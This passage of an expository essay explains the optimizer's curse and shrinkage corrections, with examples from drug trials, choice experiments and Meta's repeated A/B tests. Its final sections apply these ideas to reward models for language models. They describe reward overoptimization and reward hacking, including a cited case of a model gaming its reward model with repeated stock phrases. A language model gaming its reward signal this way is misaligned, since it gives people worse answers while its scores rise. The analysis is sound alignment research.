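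Evidence of routine use is better in drug development than in petroleum. Chuang-Stein and Kirby write that by 2010 Pfizer had a council to assess the probability of technical and regulatory success. Best says that GSK required a one-page summary of the prior and the assurance at major decisions by its governance boards. *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* later reported that GSK regularly applied assurance calculations to its research projects, and it describes the use of GSK's framework for a trial of skin treatment for premature babies in Kenya.

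These practices cover only part of what Smith and Winkler proposed in 2006. They estimate a trial's chance of success, while Smith and Winkler would correct the value by which the company ranks its projects. Suppose a drug has a 40% chance of success and a raw NPV forecast of $1 billion if it succeeds. Its expected NPV appears to be $400 million, but if the posterior mean of the NPV on success is only $500 million, the correct figure is $200 million. A sales forecast that starts from a shrunken treatment effect already contains some of the correction, so a company that corrects both quantities should estimate Summers's weight from forecasts made in the same way to avoid correcting twice.

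Newer work has made the clinical methods easier to use. *A class of computational methods to reduce selection bias* (Zhan, 2024) addresses the drop in treatment effects between Phase II and Phase III. The software package drugdevelopR can plan both phases together while discounting the Phase II result, as its guide *Bias adjustment* explains. Researchers have also extended expert elicitation to more diseases. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* describes a 2024 workshop in the United Kingdom on treatments for a complication of Crohn's disease.

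Regulators have less need than companies to correct Phase II results, because they can usually wait for Phase III. But they do need to consider the prior when a sponsor wants to use one in the analysis that supports approval. According to *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, the FDA recommends that sponsors specify their priors before collecting data and justify any later change. The article also warns that historical data may themselves suffer from selection bias. A company doesn't need the regulator's agreement to use a prior in its own investment decisions, but it would also benefit from specifying the prior in advance and justifying any later change.

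## Experiments on choosers and on the correction itself

The forecasting records of oil and drug companies combine the effects of selection, optimism, luck and changed circumstances, and nobody can rerun those decisions without the selection. Experimenters can separate these causes by comparing the options people choose with options assigned at random, or by testing a product change on one group of users and then again on another.

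### Whether people allow for selection unaided

In *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018) ran four studies with students and managers to test whether people naturally lower their expectations for whatever they choose. If they did, companies would have less need for a formula to do it. The participants estimated house prices, job candidates' scores or the money in jars, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*.

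*Curb Your Enthusiasm*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes one of the house-price experiments. People looked at listing sheets from recent sales, picked the house they thought had sold for the most, and then estimated its price. The researchers compared these estimates with estimates of single houses assigned at random. People overestimated the prices of the chosen houses significantly more than those of the assigned houses. Across the studies, people were generally unbiased when they judged an option on its own.

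Raw estimates and posterior means are both right on average for randomly assigned houses, so accuracy there doesn't show which one a person is reporting. Posterior means would also be right on average for chosen houses, but the participants' estimates weren't, so they behaved more like raw estimates. This is evidence against assuming that people's judgments already include the right correction, though a geologist who has valued hundreds of prospects may do better than someone pricing a house from a listing sheet.

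The overestimates grew when the options' true values were closer together, when people were more uncertain about them, and when there were more options. The formula for expected disappointment, k × σ²/√(τ² + σ²), predicts all three effects. The participants may still have made some correction, because someone who always made half the right correction would show the same pattern, with overestimates half as large.

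In another experiment, people gave their estimates before choosing a house and still overestimated the ones they went on to choose, so talking up a house to justify having picked it can't be the whole explanation.

Some distortion can start before the choice, however. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) gave entrepreneurs a hypothetical business opportunity, either a laundry additive or a surface for wooden furniture. The entrepreneurs then read four pieces of information written to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the opportunity. They tended to read this information as supporting whichever decision they already leaned towards. That raised their confidence, which led them to distort the next piece more. As a result, they became unjustifiably confident in rejections as well as acceptances.

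Boyle and colleagues cite a 1988 survey in which a third of the entrepreneurs were certain that their own business would succeed, but only 11% were certain that another business like theirs would. Selection and distortion may both contribute to this gap. Each entrepreneur had presumably chosen a business that looked promising to them, and may then have interpreted later news about it too favorably.

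### What overestimating the winner costs

In *From Noise to Bias*, Feiler and Tong (2022) ran five more experiments in which people chose a product to launch, forecast its demand and decided how much to produce. Under certain conditions, a product picked at random earned more than one the participants picked.

A small example shows how this can happen. Five products would each sell exactly 50,000 units. Each unit costs $8 to make and sells for $10, and unsold units are worthless. A manager forecasts sales of each product, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10,000 units, and produces the amount she forecasts. If she launches the product with the highest forecast, on average she makes about 61,600 units and earns about $6,000. If she launches one at random, on average she makes 50,000 units and earns about $60,000. The products are equally good, so she earns less with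 the highest forecast only because she makes too many units. If the products differed more, or if she could resell unsold units, choosing the highest forecast could easily beat choosing at random.

Feiler and Tong attribute the noise both to information that is an imperfect guide to a product's demand and to people misreading that information. When participants received equivalent information in a more complicated form, their forecasts became noisier and they overestimated demand for the chosen product by more. A company might therefore reduce σ just by presenting its evidence more simply.

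A second person's independent forecast of the chosen product reduced the problem considerably, even when both people had the same information. In the example, suppose flaws in the information cause errors with a standard deviation of 6,000 units and misreadings cause errors with a standard deviation of 8,000, which together give the 10,000. The winning forecast is 11,600 too high on average, with about 4,200 of that coming from the information and 7,400 from misreading it. A second person working from the same information repeats the error in the information but not the misreading, so her forecast is about 4,200 too high on average. The average of the two forecasts would be about 7,900 too high. If she doesn't know which product is the favourite, she also avoids some of the distortion that Boyle and colleagues found.

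Feiler advises choosers to "Pick the one that looks best, then curb your expectations for it." Picking the option that looks best fails when the estimates differ enough in accuracy, as with projects A and B. The advice also leaves open how much to curb expectations.

These experiments suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the person who made an estimate to discount it. They are weaker evidence about an executive who reads other people's estimates, like the one in Smith and Winkler's opening scene. She may already be sceptical of them, as the financial officers in the 1987 survey were. But those officers mostly blamed dishonesty or inexperience, and if she does too, she will probably discount a proposal according to who wrote it and give too little weight to how noisy the estimate is.

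### Companies that can test the winner again

An online shop can run an A/B test to see whether a new checkout page raises sales, by showing the page to a random half of its visitors. Large platforms run thousands of these tests at once and launch the changes that do well, so the measured effects of the launched changes tend to be larger than their true effects.

These companies have most of the inputs that an analyst of capital projects lacks. They can calculate the standard error of each result from differences in spending among visitors, so σ doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The results of many earlier tests, measured in the same way, show how much true effects vary. Companies can also test a winning change again on new users, and errors in the second result had no influence on the choice. Repeating every test would cost too much, but they can repeat some to check a correction and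 then apply it to the rest.

A team at Meta did this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, published in a short version in 2025 and a longer one in March 2026. As in Smith and Winkler's normal case, the team treats each result as a true effect plus a normal error. It sets the prior mean m at zero, because most changes to a mature product do little, and estimates a common prior variance τ² from past tests. It then multiplies τ² by a factor λ that differs from test to test, so that

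weight on the estimate = λτ²/(λτ² + σ²).

If λ is 1 for every test, this is the ordinary shrinkage weight α. As in the charity example, this would cut the highest estimates too much if a few changes had far larger effects than the rest. The hybrid method therefore gives λ its own distribution, which makes large effects more plausible. Sampling from that distribution for thousands of tests would be slow, so the team uses a single value:

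λ = [(V − m)² + τ²]/4τ².

An estimate far from the prior mean therefore gets a larger λ and a larger weight. The next table shows the result when τ and σ are both 1 percentage point.

| Raw estimate (%) | Uniform shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 7.54 |

The hybrid method cuts small estimates more than uniform shrinkage does and large ones less, and for extreme estimates the cut approaches zero. But it uses each estimate twice, first to set the prior variance and then to calculate the posterior mean, so Smith and Winkler's guarantee of zero expected disappointment doesn't apply. If the true effects are normal, with τ equal to σ, uniform shrinkage removes all of the average overestimate for the best of ten tests, while the hybrid method removes only about three quarters of it.

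### How the correction did on repeated tests

The Meta team first compared the methods in simulations. With the right prior, uniform shrinkage removed the selection bias, as the theory predicts. It did worse as the average true effect rose above the assumed zero, because it pulled the good results down too far. When the true effects had heavy tails, with extreme effects fairly common, uniform shrinkage could be less accurate than no correction at all. The hybrid method was more accurate than the raw estimates throughout these two sets of simulations.

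These results limit the earlier conclusion that a rough correction is often better than none. That conclusion allowed for a wrong weight but otherwise assumed normal distributions and a roughly correct prior mean.

A third set of simulations covered a less obvious mistake, in which a company launches a change only if it raises both clicks and revenue, but corrects the revenue estimate as if revenue alone had decided the launch. If the two true effects tend to go together, passing the test on clicks is further evidence that the effect on revenue is real. Uniform shrinkage did not use this evidence, so it reduced the estimates too much. The hybrid method had less bias when the correlation was strong, though its average squared error was still larger.

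The team then used 167 real tests that Meta had repeated with the same change on new users. Each test had about 940 units, some of which could be groups of users or advertisers. The table gives the average gap between the first test's forecast and the second test's result, and how often 90% intervals contained the true figure, as judged by the repeats. The interval figures come from the 2025 version.

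| Forecast | Average error (thousandths) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 | 92% |
| Uniform shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

Uniform shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. The repeat tests contain errors too, so no method could be expected to eliminate the average error. If the repeat tests were as noisy as the first tests and the errors were normally distributed, even someone who knew every true effect would have had an average error of about 0.91. On those assumptions, the hybrid method achieved nearly three quarters of the possible improvement.

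The average error doesn't measure the optimizer's curse directly, though, because it counts underestimates and overestimates alike. Shrinkage can make forecasts more accurate even for tests that nobody has selected. The raw intervals also did as well as the corrected ones, although strong selection should have made the raw ones miss more often. So these results are good evidence that the correction improves forecasts in general, but weaker evidence about how much it reduces disappointment in the changes a company launches.

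The Meta team also describes how to add the correction to an existing testing system, so that staff would see the corrected estimate instead of the raw one. This may affect their expectations more than their decisions. With a prior mean of zero, shrinkage never makes a positive estimate negative, so a company that launches every change with a positive estimate would launch the same changes with or without the correction. The correction can change the decision when launching has a cost. If a change must raise sales by 1% to pay for its upkeep, a raw estimate of 1.5% would justify launching it, but not if the correction shrinks that estimate to a posterior mean of 0.75%.

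### Three aims that call for different corrections

A correction that gives the best forecast may not help people choose. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish three tasks: predicting the value of the option a manager has chosen, estimating the value of the truly best option, and choosing well. They measure the quality of the choice by regret, the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen one.

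Take two options truly worth 100 and 106, whose estimates are 112 and 108. The manager chooses the first. Her estimate is 12 above the chosen option's true value and 6 above the best option's, and her regret is 6. In general,

error about the chosen option − error about the best option = regret.

An estimate that is right on average for the chosen option will be too low for the best option by the average regret, so no correction can be right on average for both unless the manager always chooses the best option.

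Berman and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with two options and between 20 and 100 people in total. They measured the difference between the options by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the true averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. These methods did best at reducing bias and regret:

| Cohen's *d* | Value of the chosen option | Value of the best option | Choosing well |
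|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Raw estimates |
| 0.8 | Raw estimates | Raw estimates | Raw estimates |

Cross-fitting splits the data in two and uses one half to choose an option and the other to estimate its value. It then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. The bootstrap works like the one for decision trees, but it resamples the data instead of drawing samples from a fitted model.

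Raw estimates do well at a *d* of 0.8 because they need little correction. With ten people per option, the expected disappointment is about 0.18 standard deviations when the options are equal and 0.04 when *d* is 0.8. When the disappointment is that small, a correction can add more error than it removes.

A manager can't choose her method from this table alone, because she doesn't know *d*, which is why she needs the experiment. She has to judge which differences are plausible, which amounts to having a prior. Berman and colleagues make a similar judgment when they assume that most challengers to a well-tested web page will have no effect.

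Corrections that need no prior can also make a sound decision harder to defend. If a new page raises sales by an estimated 2.5%, with a standard error of 1 point, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.5%, and the manager can be fairly confident of a gain. If she used half the data to choose the page and the other half to measure its effect, the same estimate would have an interval from about −0.3% to 5.3%, which includes zero. Berman and colleagues propose a method that first checks whether the options are nearly tied and then sets the interval's width accordingly. In their simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

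### Whether shrinkage improves the choice

Raw estimates gave the lowest regret in these simulations, but this doesn't contradict the claim that posterior means lead to better choices. With two options, the Bayesian method that Berman and colleagues used can't reverse the ranking. It pulls both estimates towards their average without moving either past it, so raw estimates and posterior means lead to the same choice and the same regret. Choosing on half the data leads to higher regret because it discards information.

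Shrinkage changed the choice between projects A and B because their prior mean came from outside and their estimates differed in accuracy. The main simulations in *Valuing Winners* don't test a case like this, and Meta's repeated tests measured forecasts rather than choices. Support for the claim that shrinkage improves choices still comes from the mathematics and from simulations where the analyst knows the inputs.

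The two approaches also average over different things. Berman and colleagues fix the true values and repeat the experiment, so they count it as a weakness that shrinkage can undervalue an option that is far better than the rest. Smith and Winkler average over all the true values that the prior allows. A platform that runs thousands of tests has good reason to average as Smith and Winkler do, because its tests will cover the whole range of true effects. A company making one large investment can still use the same average to express its uncertainty, but it won't have many decisions over which the errors can cancel out.

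### One-off investments

Meta's success with an adjustable prior variance may not carry over to capital projects, because the method depends on a reliable σ. A very high estimate is fairly good evidence of a large effect in a randomised test with a well-measured standard error, but in an oil field valuation it may instead be a sign of a modelling mistake.

Projects A and B, with estimates of 180 and 150, show the danger. The hybrid formula gives them posterior means of 127 and 140, so B still ranks first. But if the analyst thought A's σ was 30 instead of 60, the hybrid formula would give A a posterior mean of 154, clearly ahead of B, whereas the ordinary formula would give a tie. A company that can't measure its errors well should therefore be wary of a method that gives extreme estimates a lot of weight.

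Independent second forecasts are easier to use in other settings because they need no prior and no archive. They helped in Feiler and Tong's experiment even though both forecasters had the same information, as colleagues in a company often do.

Companies should also keep the valuations that didn't lead to approval. The Meta team points out that its correction works when a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass, but not when it tests one change repeatedly and counts only the tests that pass. Sponsors can do the same with a stalled investment by revaluing it every year until it clears the threshold. Suppose four independent valuations of an unchanged prospect come out at $85 million, $100 million, $115 million and $160 million, with a prior mean of $100 million and a τ and σ of $30 million. The company will value the prospect at $130 million if it corrects only the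 last valuation, but at $112 million if it uses all four.

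## Priors, error variances and shared errors in reward models

Developers of language models also choose among noisy estimates, and they know less about the errors than an online shop does. A language model can write thousands of responses to one prompt, more than people could read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score them. If they keep the response with the highest score, they are subject to the optimizer's curse. The true value μ of a response is how good people would find it after careful thought, and its score is the value estimate V.

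### Scores learned from comparisons

People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one. Developers therefore show them pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual way of turning these choices into scores. It relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + exp[−(score of A − score of B)]).

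Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The model can then score responses that nobody has compared.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the distribution of responses hasn't changed. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n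 is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for 16 responses and 3.6 for 100.

Best-of-n is the closer match to Smith and Winkler's problem, because the options exist before anyone chooses.

### How much best-of-n overrates its pick

Suppose the true values of the responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with mean zero, the errors are independent, and τ and σ are both 1. The formula for expected disappointment, k × σ²/√(τ² + σ²), then gives the fourth column of this table:

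| Responses | Average score of the pick | Its average true value | Expected disappointment | Average true value of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The last column shows what a developer could get by scoring every response without error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies cautious versions of best-of-n, derives this ceiling for normally distributed rewards.

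Sampling more responses improves the pick, but only half of each gain in score reflects a real improvement. Shrinkage halves every score, so the predicted value of the pick among 16 responses falls from 2.50 to 1.25. When σ is the same for every response, shrinkage doesn't change which one is picked. The correction would still matter to a developer who sends a response only if its score exceeds some minimum, or who reports rising scores as progress.

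Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the theory on a similar choice that involves no reward model. A language model rewrites its own instructions four times, and the program keeps the best rewrite if it beats the current instructions on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the average rewrite was 5.0 percentage points too high. Shrinkage brought it within 0.6 points of the advantage on questions not used in the choice.

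Over whole runs, however, acceptance rules based on posterior means didn't produce better instructions than keeping the highest scorer. The formula gave all four rewrites the same error variance, so shrinkage could change whether the program accepted the winner but not which rewrite won. The runs also reused the same questions in each round, so errors accumulated. The final instructions scored 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

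### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted preference probabilities match the observed frequencies. When it predicts an 80% chance that people will prefer one response, they should prefer that response about 80% of the time.

Raw scores with independent errors fail this test. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true values, with τ and σ both 1. When one response's score is 2 higher than another's, its true value is only 1 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. People will therefore prefer it about 70% of the time, although applying the formula to the scores gives 88%.

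A developer can fix this by multiplying all scores by a factor fitted to people's choices. For this pair the factor would be about 0.42, a little below the shrinkage weight of 0.5, because uncertainty about the true difference also pulls the probability towards 50%. This method shrinks the scores without an explicit prior, much as an oil company could estimate α by regressing outcomes on estimates. The scores of a well-calibrated model are therefore already close to posterior means and need no further shrinkage.

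Recent reward models do fairly well on this measure. The usual statistic, expected calibration error, groups predictions by their stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *WildReward* (2026) fitted an adjustment of this kind on half of a set of labelled pairs and found an average gap of under 3 percentage points on the other half. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a model that predicts a probability for each quality grade had a calibration error of 5.2%, compared with 26.7% for the baseline. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models on predicting the best of four responses and found that those with higher leaderboard scores tended to be better calibrated.

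Good calibration on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration for the top-scored response out of a thousand. Imagine that one response in a thousand repeats stock phrases in a way that earns a higher score than any ordinary response, although its true value is −1. About one random pair in 500 contains such a response, so the flaw can add at most 0.2 percentage points to the measured calibration error. Best-of-n will choose the flawed response whenever it is present. With τ and σ both 1 for ordinary responses, the results are:

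| Responses | Chance that at least one is flawed | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.21 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

The pick improves at first and then becomes worse than a response chosen at random, while its score keeps rising. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes such a response, written by a language model after long training against a reward model. Asked for a company that gives back to the community, the language model repeated phrases about ensuring compliance and quality. The reward model scored this response 7.1, while the larger model that stood in for human judgment scored it −0.9.

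*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about decision rules learned from data and then evaluated with a predictive model. Researchers often defend such evaluations by noting that the model is accurate, calibrated, or trained on separate data. None of these defenses excludes the possibility that the gains come from the winner's curse, even when the data come from a randomized trial.

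A developer could test a reward model's calibration on the responses it selects by asking people to compare the top-scored of n responses with a randomly chosen one, using the same n as in practice. Meta did much the same for its products when it repeated tests of winning changes.

### Experiments with a gold reward

Collecting enough human judgments for such a test is expensive, so researchers often treat a large model's scores as the truth and call them the gold reward. They use the large model to label pairs of responses, train a smaller reward model on the labels, and then check the gold reward of the responses that the smaller model rates highest.

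Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and their reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. They created 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth of them for testing. As they selected harder against a reward model, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, they described the curve as

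gain in gold reward = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also derived the shrinkage formula for a score that equals the gold reward plus independent noise. With normal distributions, it is the same as Smith and Winkler's, though Gao and colleagues didn't use it to correct scores. They noted that under this formula the expected gold reward never falls as the score rises. Since the gold reward did fall, independent noise couldn't be the whole explanation. They attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary pairs that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped helping.

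*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same kind of curve in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so the problem persists even without a separate reward model.

These experiments used models that are now small and old. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

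This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, but ln M did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment is good evidence that the benefit of more data grows slowly, but it doesn't determine the exact curve.

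Aouad and colleagues explain the result by comparing the task to choosing among normally distributed values on the basis of limited comparisons. Their theory gives a ceiling on the gain:

gain ≤ τ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the chance that any given response is relevant to the prompt. If p were one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons would support a KL divergence of at most about 6.4, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,600 responses. Sampling more than that couldn't raise the ceiling.

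A developer can come close to this ceiling by using the posterior mean of the gold reward as the score. The expected score of the chosen response then equals its expected gold reward, as in Smith and Winkler's theorem. Ordinary reward model training does not guarantee this equality.

All of these experiments measure the gap between a reward model and a gold model. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can also differ from what people want, for instance when labellers choose a response that only appears to do what they asked. No experiment that relies on a gold model can detect this second gap.

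### The prior

In some ways, a prior is easier to obtain for responses than for capital projects. A developer can sample 1,000 responses to one prompt and estimate the total variance of their scores to within about 4%, while an estimate from ten projects is typically wrong by nearly half. People can also label responses that the reward model ranked low, whereas an oil company sees outcomes only for the fields it developed.

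The true values are still hidden, so the developer can't divide the total variance into τ² and σ² from scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that this holds for any number of scoring models. Suppose every model gives long responses one extra point. Long responses may really be one point better, or every model may overrate them by a point. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs evidence from outside the models to tell which is true.

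Agreement between labellers provides some outside evidence about τ. If all the responses were equally good, two people labelling the same pair would agree half the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement at 60 to 75%. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula and see randomly chosen pairs, this implies a τ of roughly 0.8 to 2. The estimate treats all disagreement as noise, but people may want different things from a response.

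The prior mean raises a difficulty that oil and drug companies don't have, since they measure value in money or in patients' outcomes. Comparisons between responses fix a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. If the model added 10 points to every response to one prompt and nothing to the responses to another, its predicted preferences would be the same. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the original language model's responses averaged zero. This makes it easy to set a prior mean relative to a typical response, but it doesn't show whether the typical response is good, which a developer who wants to withhold bad answers also needs to know.

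Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change which response wins under that model, but it can ruin a combination of several models. Suppose one model scores three responses at 0, 1 and 3, and another scores them at 12, 11 and 10. A cautious developer who takes the lower score for each response will use only the first model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

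The spread τ can also differ between prompts. Answers to a simple factual question may be nearly equal in quality, while poems vary a great deal. If a judge gives absolute scores, pooling the prompts would also inflate the estimate of τ, because it would include differences in average quality between prompts. Suppose τ and σ are both 1 within each prompt, and the average quality of responses varies between prompts with a variance of 4. Pooling would give a shrinkage weight of 5/6, but the correct weight for comparing responses to one prompt is 1/2. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 prompts by Landesberg, who found that agreement across all prompts greatly overstated how well a judge could choose between responses to the same prompt.

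### The error variance

Unlike a clinical trial, a reward model doesn't provide a standard error, so developers have to find σ in some other way.

Several people could label the same pair. If 15 out of 20 prefer the first response, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference of 1.1 between the two, with a standard error of about 0.5. This measures the noise in the labels for that pair, but it takes 20 judgments. It doesn't measure the reward model's errors on responses that nobody labelled, which best-of-n is most likely to pick. It also misses mistakes that most labellers make, such as trusting a confident tone.

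Developers can instead train several reward models as an ensemble, combine their scores, and measure how much the scores differ. A large spread suggests that the training data provide little information about a response. But a small spread doesn't show that the scores are right, since the models may all have learned the same mistake.

Yang and colleagues developed a third approach, a Bayesian reward model. They start from a prior on the model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) and estimate how far the weights could move without fitting the comparisons much worse. This gives each response a bell curve of possible scores with variance Λ, which tends to be larger for responses unlike those in the training data.

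The centre of this bell curve is the ordinary score. Yang and colleagues therefore lower uncertain scores by subtracting a penalty:

corrected score = score − k × Λ,

where k is a number they vary by hand. They also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, which worked about as well.

Smith and Winkler's prior describes the true values of the options, while this one describes the weights of a network. If the prior on the weights were right, the ordinary score would be close to a posterior mean, and choosing the response with the highest score would cause hardly any disappointment. The need for a penalty suggests that this prior describes the true quality of responses poorly. The penalty can still resemble a proper correction, because if Λ is treated as the error variance, subtracting k × Λ gives the posterior mean for an exponential prior with mean 1/k. Wiklund and Burman's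 drug example used the same formula.

Unlike shrinkage with equal error variances, the penalty can change the pick. Take two responses, with a prior mean of zero and a τ of 1:

| | Score | Error variance | Posterior mean, normal prior | Score minus 0.5 × variance | Score minus 0.25 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Response B | 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.75 | 2.875 |

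The normal formula picks B. The penalty picks B if k is 0.5 and A if k is 0.25, so the developer needs some evidence to base k on.

Yang and colleagues tested their method with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 70-million-parameter reward model and up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without the penalty, the gold reward fell when n was large. The penalty improved the gold reward considerably, and combining the penalty with an ensemble improved it further.

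Researchers have since tried to give the penalty a firmer basis. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should produce a distribution of rewards for each response, from which a single principle gives the score to use in training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward itself as the unknown quantity and updates its distribution from a few examples of what the user wants. This is closer to Smith and Winkler's approach than a prior on weights, but the examples must still resemble the responses that the developer will later choose from.

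### Errors that reward models share

Errors shared by all the projects in Kettunen and Salo's portfolios did little harm, and the constant that a reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt resembles those errors. But the members of an ensemble may all overrate the same response, and averaging their scores can't remove that error.

Suppose again that τ and σ are 1 and that the developer picks the best of 16 responses, now using the average score of several reward models. The expected disappointment depends on how strongly the models' errors about the same response are correlated:

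| Reward models averaged | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.72 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of reward models would leave more than half of the disappointment.

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models, all starting from the same model pretrained on a large amount of general text. The five members learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random numbers used in training. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. They then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses by the members' average score, their lowest score, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the members.

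Compared with a typical single model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70 to 75% with noisy ones. The gold reward did not fall at any n under the two cautious rules, but with noisy labels it eventually fell under the average score.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model, and were less optimistic. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, then used the comparisons to train five reward models from each. All the reward models of one size were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but two with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

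Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than ensembles with common pretraining. In a test on summaries, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones. It rated the chosen summary higher 90% of the time for ensembles with varied pretraining, 87.3% for ensembles with common pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The larger model was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

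Varied pretraining didn't remove every shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues found five output patterns that reinforcement learning exaggerated because every reward model in the ensemble rewarded them. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant responses in the human comparisons and roughly 50% after training. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and vaguer when it was for factual accuracy.

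A developer who estimates error from the spread of scores between reward models will miss the errors the models share. Suppose five reward models have errors with a σ of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The spread between their scores reflects only the errors they don't share, which have a variance of 0.5. Dividing by five gives an error variance of 0.1 for the average score, but the true value is 0.6. If the developer also estimates τ² by subtracting 0.1 from the variance of the average scores, the shrinkage weight will be 0.94 instead of 0.63, and about five sixths of the disappointment will remain.

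Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging four reward models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured the errors against another model's scores, and any noise in those scores adds the same error to all four measurements.

Another test used school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. With 32 responses to choose from, an ensemble of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also overrated its picks less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average at finding correct answers. The language model that wrote the responses solved only 3% of the problems, so these results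 may not carry over to stronger models.

To measure shared errors, Afrin and Shihab propose that the developer measure the ensemble's errors against two outside measures of quality, much like having two independent teams value the same projects. If the errors in those measures are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors, the covariance between the two sets of measured errors gives the ensemble's true error variance. For mathematics, one measure can be an exact check of the answer. Open-ended writing has no such check, and the two outside models they tried there had a correlation of −0.21, so at least one of them was a poor guide to quality. Even for mathematics, 80 pairs of responses were far too few to give a useful upper limit on the error variance. Afrin and Shihab estimate that it would take about 100,000 pairs.

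### Responses that change during training

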